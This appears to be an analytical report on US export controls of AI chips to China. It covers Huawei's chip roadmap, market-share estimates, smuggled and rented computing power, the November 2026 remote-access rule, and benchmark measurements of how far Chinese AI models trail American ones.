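China looks much stronger when AI chips are counted by unit rather than by computing power, because each of its high-end chips does much less work than a current Nvidia chip. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to ship a total of 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, about 13% of the world market (DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*).

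### Lithography, memory and the gap through 2030

SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older machines that use light of a longer wavelength and exposes each layer several times to print fine details. That makes production slower and more error-prone. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to replace ASML's most advanced ones before 2030.

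Even the older machines are mostly foreign. Patel and colleagues note that ASML could still ship some that can print 7-nanometre-class chips, SMIC's current generation, and that Dutch and Japanese rules often came months after American ones or not at all. Chinese companies used the delays to stockpile equipment. SMIC's growth in capacity is therefore evidence of gaps in the controls as well as Chinese progress.

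Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips with each generation until 2028. Since SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser, most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. This is the main reason Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will remain three to four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

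Huawei's long-term answer is to stack two or more layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Most of the tools for bonding two layers are not subject to export controls. But a two-layer stack works only if both dies work. At the 12% yield in the earlier illustration, only about 1% of stacks of large dies would work, even if bonding never failed. Huawei is starting with small phone chips and plans to use the technique in Ascend chips from 2030.

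Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its new systems link 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Chips in Huawei's system can't all exchange data at full speed, so its performance depends heavily on how well software divides up the work. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge them.

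More memory would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese makers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 to 9 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output of computing power in 2028.

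All these percentages are comparisons with Nvidia, but oversight also depends on the absolute amount of computing power, because the amount needed to train a dangerous model doesn't depend on how much Nvidia's customers have. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are almost 70 times the 13,000 H100s that could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone. That many chips could train many models that outsiders would want to know about, even if Huawei remained behind Nvidia.

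### Huawei's announcements of September 2026

On 17 September 2026, Huawei said it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The 960DT, which is for training, is three quarters ahead of the previous schedule (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The Ascend 970 is to follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, and Huawei also introduced a computing cluster, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD (ABC News, *Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026).

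The earlier launch would narrow the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips somewhat. Epoch AI had projected that in 2027 Nvidia's best chip, Rubin, would be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's, the Ascend 950. If the 960DT arrives on time with twice the 950's performance, Rubin will be about nine times as powerful as Huawei's best chip. But the 960DT's rated performance would then only be about the same as that of the H100, which Nvidia started shipping in 2022.

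Launch dates also don't show how many chips Huawei can make, and the company admitted at the same event that supply can't keep up with demand. It had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DTs for 2026.

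The Ascend 950DT's memory is nearly as fast as that of Nvidia's H200, but its arithmetic is about half as fast. Some analysts call the Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200, which is fair only for the 950DT's memory. Its slower arithmetic makes the 950DT much better suited to running models than to training them, and leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips.

### Market shares

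Published figures for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market range from 95% to zero, mostly because sources cover different years and count different things.

| Year | Share | Source and measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the controls | About 95% | Jensen Huang, for Nvidia |
| 2024 | 66% | Bernstein, Nvidia's share of AI chips |
| 2025 | 55% | IDC, Nvidia's share of cards shipped |
| 2025 | 54%, later about 40% | Bernstein, Nvidia's share of AI chips |
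| 2025 | 34% | TrendForce, all foreign suppliers' share of AI servers |
| 2026 | 21% (forecast) | TrendForce, all foreign suppliers' share of AI servers |
| 2026 | 8% (forecast) | Bernstein, Nvidia's share of AI chips |
| 2026 | Zero | Jensen Huang, for Nvidia |

Huang gave the 95% figure in an interview while arguing for freer exports (ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026)). It may be exaggerated, but Nvidia clearly dominated the market before October 2022. Bernstein, a brokerage, put Nvidia's share at 66% for 2024 and 54% for 2025, as reported in TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). By June 2026 the estimate for 2025 had dropped to about 40%, so even figures for past years are uncertain.

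For 2026, Bernstein expected Nvidia to have 8% of China's AI chip market and AMD 12%, which together are close to the 21% that the research firm TrendForce forecasts for all foreign suppliers. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that TrendForce expects Chinese chip companies to take 56% and chips that internet companies design for themselves another 23%.

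"Zero" was too low, given the $2.4 billion in licensed sales that Betz reported for a single quarter of 2026. If an H200 cost about $25,000, that would buy nearly 100,000 chips, with more than a tenth of Huawei's estimated computing power for the whole year. *Jensen Huang Said Its China AI Business Was Dead* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Reuters also found Chinese records of $3.2 billion in procurement, which cast doubt on Huang's claim.

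A company's share of cards sold can also differ from its share of computing power. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards to China in 2025 and Huawei 812,000, according to IDC. But McGuire calculates that the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip approved for China that year. If every Nvidia card had been an H20, they would have totalled less than 370,000 H100-equivalents. The 653,000 Ascend 910Cs that Patel and colleagues forecast for Huawei would alone total over 500,000. Huawei may therefore have overtaken Nvidia's legal sales in raw computing power a year before it did so in market share.

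A rising domestic share doesn't necessarily mean that China has more computing power. Chinese vendors shipped 1.65 million of the 4 million AI cards sold in China in 2025. If foreign companies had sold nothing, the domestic share would have been 100% instead of 41%, but the country would have received fewer than half as many cards. Chinese output is growing, but not fast enough to meet demand. In August 2026, Huawei's Ascend 910C was sold out, and domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Smuggled chips and data centres rented abroad fill part of the shortage.

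### Whether the controls sped up substitution

China's central government backed its 2014 semiconductor policy with a national investment fund, and its Made in China 2025 plan, released in 2015, set targets for making more of the country's chips at home. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC the next year. Huawei had already released CANN, the software programmers use to run AI models on its Ascend chips, in 2018.

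Eight years of subsidies had persuaded few Chinese companies to use Chinese AI chips. If Huang is right, domestic suppliers and AMD together held about 5% of the market before the controls. By 2025 Chinese vendors had 41%, so the shift in orders to them is the clearest sign that the controls mattered.

Growth in the number of chips sold is much weaker evidence than the change in market share. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after the first rule, and demand for AI chips then soared around the world. Huawei would probably have sold more chips under free trade too. But the boom doesn't explain the change in market share, because buyers who could choose freely would presumably have kept preferring Nvidia. Beijing's pressure to buy domestic chips explains part of the change, but that pressure was partly a reaction to the controls.

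The evidence that export controls drove investment in Chinese chipmaking is mixed. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. But earlier sanctions against Huawei could account for much of that spending, because the company had lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020 and needed factories for its phone chips too. The third round of the national chip fund, launched in May 2024, put $2 billion into Changxin, but the fund had already raised two rounds before the October 2022 controls.

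The export controls may help Huawei's software more in the long run. Nvidia improved its software over years of working with demanding customers who found its faults. Epoch AI points out that the controls now push such customers towards Huawei, whose software could improve in the same way. The effect is small so far. Huawei reports only 5,270 developers a month for its AI chips, and Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's software for those chips, years behind Nvidia's equivalent.

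Researchers at CSIS argue, based on the industry's response, that the controls accelerate Chinese self-sufficiency. In their account, Chinese chipmakers used to prefer proven foreign equipment, so Chinese toolmakers had trouble finding customers to test and improve their products. When the supply of foreign tools became unreliable, the chipmakers had to turn to local suppliers. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu similarly said in 2025 that export controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain (Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*).

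Critics of this argument look at output instead of effort. McGuire concludes from Huawei's small share of world production that the controls are working, and Epoch AI finds that they have made Huawei's progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive". Patel and colleagues' two scenarios for 2026 are more useful for judging the controls than Huawei's share, because they differ only in access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They estimate that Huawei could have made over 5 million chips without the memory controls, instead of 300,000.

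If the United States had restricted only finished chips, Huawei would probably be selling far more AI chips today, with Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The component controls make each Chinese AI chip harder to produce, but they also make Changxin the main lawful source of HBM for Chinese chipmakers. SemiAnalysis expects Changxin's HBM production to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Changxin would have much less reason to expand so quickly if Samsung could sell to the same customers.

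The controls have therefore probably reduced the number of AI chips China makes while increasing the share of Chinese parts in them. This partly supports the critics' claim about timing, but the acceleration is clearer in orders and memory than in China's total supply of computing power, which the controls have so far held back.

### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

Beijing has repeatedly discouraged Chinese companies from buying chips that Washington allowed. It reportedly barred purchases of the H20 in 2025, and it was already steering buyers to domestic chips when President Trump agreed to sales of the H200. Many of the data centres that local governments built in 2025 also came with unwritten instructions to buy Chinese chips, according to the IDC report.

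Beijing still preferred domestic suppliers after it was offered the H200, a much better chip than the H20. McGuire thinks China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips, since China was too short of computing power to turn any away. If that were the whole explanation, China should then have bought many H200s. McGuire had considered a scenario in which it bought 3 million in 2026, which would provide more than three times the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei that year. Actual sales seem to have been much smaller, though American licence conditions may also have limited them.

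Chinese AI companies could train and run larger models with the missing H200s, but the Chinese government seems willing to hold them back, at least in part, to protect Huawei's customer base. While American officials can offer chips, Beijing decides how many of them Chinese companies may buy, and it can close the market again once Huawei can supply more.

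## Estimates of smuggled chips and rented foreign computing power

Chinese AI companies want far more computing power than they can get from Huawei's production and the imports Beijing allows. They get much of the rest from smuggled Nvidia chips and from data centres they rent abroad. The best public estimates suggest that until late 2026 they relied more on smuggling and renting than on Chinese products. These estimates count against the first step of the backfire argument, which is that companies respond to lost imports mainly by switching to Chinese products.

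### Where China's computing power comes from

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part analysis in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, is the fullest public attempt to estimate China's total computing power. In the first part, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips from each source, using company accounts, tender documents, court cases and press reports.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
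| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the Chinese-made total, and many of its chips contain Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. Almost half of the legally imported computing power comes from 1.5 million H20s.

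The table leaves out the H200s that Nvidia has sold to China under licence. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland. According to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), Beijing withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 more from Hong Kong, which would have more than doubled China's legal imports.

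In the second part, Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China would need for the work its AI industry does. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other uses keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running at any moment. ChinaTalk assumes that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, which implies 431,000 installed chips, and adds 128,000 for training. It then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, because many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run:

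(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

The two authors did not compare numbers until they had finished, so the agreement looks impressive. But changing the 20% to 10% or 30% moves the answer to 5.6 or 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice, since the 431,000 already includes idle chips. Training keeps about 34,000 chips busy on average over a year. Dividing only the busy chips by 20% gives

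(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million.

The demand estimate is therefore weak support for the supply count.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's total would be about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The estimates differ mostly because Epoch AI counted Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies legally own, and left out smuggled chips and rented capacity. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips come to just under 6% of the world total, but they don't independently confirm Epoch AI's estimate because ChinaTalk took many of them from Epoch AI.

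A later Epoch AI study, *Geopolitics of AI*, used customs records to work out where chips are, regardless of who owns them. It found that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's total, excluding rented capacity, is 9%. People who agree on the number of chips can therefore put China's share at 5%, 10% or 14%.

### How analysts estimate smuggling

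Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

One method starts from known cases. Indictments and press investigations describe missing or diverted chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then divides it by an assumed detection rate to account for undetected smuggling. It considers rates from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

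The other method estimates sales on the black market inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that reach users without a dealer. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 chips, with an even wider range.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal trade and reach a user, so the two methods should give similar answers, and they roughly do. But two companies, the American server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases.

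The evidence on Megaspeed has changed since Epoch AI published its estimate. Nvidia's audit initially found about 86,000 of the at least 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported, and Epoch AI counted the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them at other warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the total from known cases falls by about 40%. But Grunewald also cites a press report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, some of which may already be included in that total.

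Other estimates provide limited confirmation because some of them draw on the same work. ChinaTalk extended an earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors made the Supermicro case public.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Two countries that trade with each other both record the goods, so China's imports from Malaysia should roughly match Malaysia's exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about

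3.2 ÷ 2.5 × 141,000 ≈ 180,000 H100-equivalents,

or more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median. The gap isn't proof of smuggling, because customs services may classify the same goods differently and not every server contains AI chips. It is still hard to explain away a sixfold difference, and it concerns only one country.

Seizures reveal very little of the trade. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth about $13 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars. In October they stopped servers worth $12.2 million (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). Together, the two shipments are worth less than 1% of the gap in the trade records.

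The true amount may well be above Epoch AI's median. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 draws 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s. Many of the chips are probably newer and do more work per watt. But even 1.6 million H100-equivalents, the top of Epoch AI's range, would be 8% of the world's total and less than a third of what Google owns.

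### Rented computing power

Until November 2026 Chinese companies could generally rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without breaking American law. Kok and colleagues quote an estimate by Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. The share is 36% according to ChinaTalk's figures.

Rented foreign computing power is the least certain part of the total. Zakaria added up known projects, the largest of which was a data-centre cluster for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, and then allowed for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies how much of their capacity served Chinese customers, and none would say. According to King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could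 raise China's computing power by more than 60%.

Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that overseas capacity for Chinese firms would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. ChinaTalk had already estimated about 1 million earlier in 2026, so the projection's starting point is in doubt. By both estimates, renting was a very large source of computing power. The projected growth of 1.8 million is about twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

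Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with others in the same data centre, so the customer's distance hardly matters. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes rented capacity as crucial for Chinese developers who want to train leading models.

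Some of this renting would happen without the controls. ByteDance, for example, owns TikTok and would probably want data centres near its users abroad anyway. But the controls do explain why a company that wants Nvidia's best chips has to use them outside China.

### First effects of the November 2026 rule

Within days of the new rule on remote access, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China" and that the company's next model would take longer to train (Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Alibaba also warned that the rule could affect its data-centre plans abroad (Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Its chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of capacity.

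Smaller companies may suffer more, since they would have to rent from their larger rivals. The AI company Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, warned that without overseas computing power the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

Kok and colleagues report that bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At least two companies that build servers with Nvidia chips suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia.

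Some Chinese spending on AI chips is going to domestic suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, but is considering shifting up to half of its budget for buying and renting chips from Nvidia to domestic suppliers, according to AsiaOne. It may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, while Alibaba and ByteDance plan to spend more on chips they design themselves.

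This is unusually direct evidence that cutting off access to American chips causes Chinese companies to switch to domestic ones, because the companies changed their plans within weeks of a specific rule. However, it comes from anonymous sources, and the companies haven't settled the amounts because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. The shift also suggests that renting had been holding back demand for Chinese chips. As long as Tencent could use Nvidia's chips in Malaysia, it had less reason to put up with Enflame's in China. Closing gaps in the controls therefore strengthens the incentive to switch to Chinese chips, which is what critics worry about.

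A larger budget doesn't immediately produce more chips, however. SMIC is already running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC or Samsung. For now, much of the extra money may only affect who gets the available chips and at what price. Three of Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, which fits the earlier pattern of more orders for Chinese suppliers but less computing power overall.

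### What outsiders can learn about each source

| Source | Records outside China | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented abroad | The operator's contracts, payments and records of use | Usually what the customer trained |
| Legally imported | The seller's shipping records and licence applications | What happened after delivery |
| Smuggled | The seller's record of the first delivery | Where the chip is and who uses it |
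| Made in China | Some sales of foreign tools and parts to chipmakers | How many chips work, who bought them and what for |

Rented computing power is the source that outsiders can most easily observe and affect. The cloud operator has to know whom to bill, how many chips the customer used and for how long. It can also cut the customer off, which a company that sold the chips outright can't do.

Foreign governments get this information only if they can make the operator share it. An American cloud company has to obey American law, but the case of Megaspeed suggests that an address in another country may guarantee little oversight. Its customer Alibaba reportedly lent it money, and reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees, according to Grunewald. ChinaTalk called for a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. The November rule partly moves towards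 this, for example by requiring monthly reports from American companies that are exempt from its licences for South-East Asia and Brazil (Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

Smuggled chips are the hardest to track because their makers' shipping records don't show where they end up. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte said it had shipped the server to Malaysia. An analyst who relied on Gigabyte's records would have counted those chips in Malaysia. Chips that can report their location might solve this problem, if smugglers couldn't defeat the check.

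Chinese-made chips are partly visible to outsiders. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment and about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. But satellites can't show what the chips are computing, and smaller sites are easier to miss. For this reason, staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, treat their count of China's known AI systems as a lower bound.

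A large data centre of Huawei chips may be easier to find than the same number of smuggled Nvidia chips spread over many small sites. The controls also created a hidden supply of foreign chips, which doesn't fit the contrast critics usually draw between visible foreign chips and hidden Chinese ones. China still depends on Nvidia for this supply, but outsiders get almost none of the oversight that such dependence should give them.

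### What closing the rental route changes

A simple calculation with ChinaTalk's figures shows how the November rule could affect oversight. It assumes that foreign suppliers can see all legally imported and rented computing power and none of the rest, which overstates what their records cover. The last row also assumes that Chinese-made chips replace a fifth of the lost capacity.

| | Total H100-equivalents | Visible | Hidden | Visible share |
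| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the rule | 2,842,000 | 1,486,000 | 1,356,000 | 52% |
| Renting ends, nothing replaces it | 1,816,000 | 460,000 | 1,356,000 | 25% |
| Renting ends, Chinese chips replace a fifth | 2,021,000 | 460,000 | 1,561,000 | 23% |

If nothing replaces the rented chips, China loses 36% of its computing power and the visible share falls by half, but the amount of hidden computing power stays the same. The lower share makes oversight look much worse, although China has gained no new place to train a model in secret.

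Hidden computing power grows only when Chinese companies replace what they lost. Replacing a fifth of the loss would take about 205,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and would increase hidden computing power by 15%. Replacing all of it would take more than Huawei's entire estimated output for that year. Not all of Huawei's new chips would count as replacements, because Chinese companies would have bought many of them anyway.

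The total also doesn't show changes in how companies use their chips. A company that trained its models in Malaysia and served its users from data centres in China might now have to do both in China. The hidden chips would be the same ones as before, but some would now train new models, the activity outsiders most want to know about. Users would get slower service, and the operator in Malaysia would no longer have a record of the training run.

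The rule's effect will probably be smaller at first than the table suggests, because the US government may license some of the data centres, and larger later, because renting was growing so fast. If the Institute for Progress was right, the rule could deny Chinese companies another 1.8 million H100-equivalents that they would have gained abroad by the end of 2027. Defenders of the controls see this as computing power that China won't have, while critics object that foreign companies would have owned it, kept records of it and been able to switch it off.

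## Measurements of how far Chinese AI models trail

On most broad tests, the best Chinese AI models of mid-2026 could do what the best American models had done four to eight months earlier. This lag can't show whether the export controls work, because Chinese companies built these models partly with foreign chips and probably with help from American models. Some critics still cite the shortness of the lag as proof that the controls have failed, and some defenders cite its persistence as proof that they work. Models trained on Chinese chips are better evidence of whether those chips are good enough for frontier AI.

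### From test scores to months

Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks such as solving maths problems or repairing software faults, to measure what an AI model can do. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail almost every task and later ones solve almost all of them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. It set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

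A Chinese model's lag is the number of months between its release and that of the first American model to score at least as high. Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 19 May 2026, and it scores 153.2 in Epoch AI's data. The first American model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.4 and was released six months earlier, on 18 November 2025.

That estimate slightly understates Qwen's lag, because American progress comes in jumps. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 in October 2025. If American ability had grown smoothly, it would have passed Qwen's level between the two releases, so the lag was between 6.0 and 7.4 months.

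Errors in the scores matter more. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point is worth

12 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.86 months.

Epoch AI's range for Qwen3.7-Max is 150.8 to 160.4. At the top of that range, Qwen would have been less than a month behind, so a difference of one or two months between two studies means very little.

### Results for 2026

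The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science, maths and abstract reasoning. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI converts ability into points, and 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro got 800 points, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, got 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore higher by a factor of

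10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14.

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

On DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro appeared to be only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and developers could not tune their models to the ones that were private. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

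CAISI belongs to a government that would like its export controls to look effective, but Epoch AI's index gives almost the same result for V4 Pro, putting it just below GPT-5. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, while Epoch AI gives a slightly higher score to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days before V4 Pro. By that score, the best Chinese model of April 2026 was only five months behind.

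The next Chinese models did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed similarly overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and similarly in cybersecurity to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found that GLM-5.2 trails by four to seven months on cybersecurity, compared with six to ten for earlier models with downloadable weights (the numbers that training produces). But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds no further narrowing with the newer GLM-5.3.

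The measured lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, depends heavily on the choice of test. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third in the world on its own index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from that index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months from an estimated score on Epoch AI's scale. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short coding problems and tasks that models carry out as agents, areas where Kimi K3 is strong.

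| Chinese model | Release | Tested by | Comparable American models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Epoch AI, overall | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Epoch AI, overall | Gemini 3 Pro | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | UK AISI, cybersecurity | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 4–7 months |
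| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01, estimate on Epoch AI's scale | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months |

Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models at attacking computer systems. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the American models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 exploit tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, the American models completed an average of 28.5 of 32 steps and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 is also weak at some professional work. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, the best Chinese model passed 1.6% and Kimi K3 passed none. Several of the American models in that test are newer than Kimi K3, which explains part of the difference.

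Reports that give the gap as a percentage tend to make it look smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. The best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). This comparison uses ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A 2.7% lead on a rating of about 1,500 is roughly 40 points, which means people prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. Voters may not notice much difference on everyday questions even if one model is far better at long or difficult work.

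METR, an American research organisation, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. This would be a useful comparison, but METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases. In spring 2026 there were no results for Chinese models on its current set of tasks, according to the forum post *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*. Using an older set, METR had estimated about 54 minutes for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, close to its result for an Anthropic model released eight months earlier.

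### Whether the lag has changed since 2022

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Most results for 2026 are at or slightly below that average. The lag may have shrunk a little, but it has neither closed nor clearly grown. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, so it can't show whether the lag changed when the controls began in October 2022.

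News reports in 2026 described opposite trends within three months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted CAISI's results for V4 Pro as a sign that China was losing ground. In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the performance gap had fallen from 9% to 6% in one month. Such figures can change quickly when either country releases a new model.

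The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant, if American progress speeds up. On Epoch AI's index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 5 points in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and by about 8 points in both December 2025 and June 2026. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task a model could complete. If that still holds, an 8-point lead means the American model can handle tasks about three times as long.

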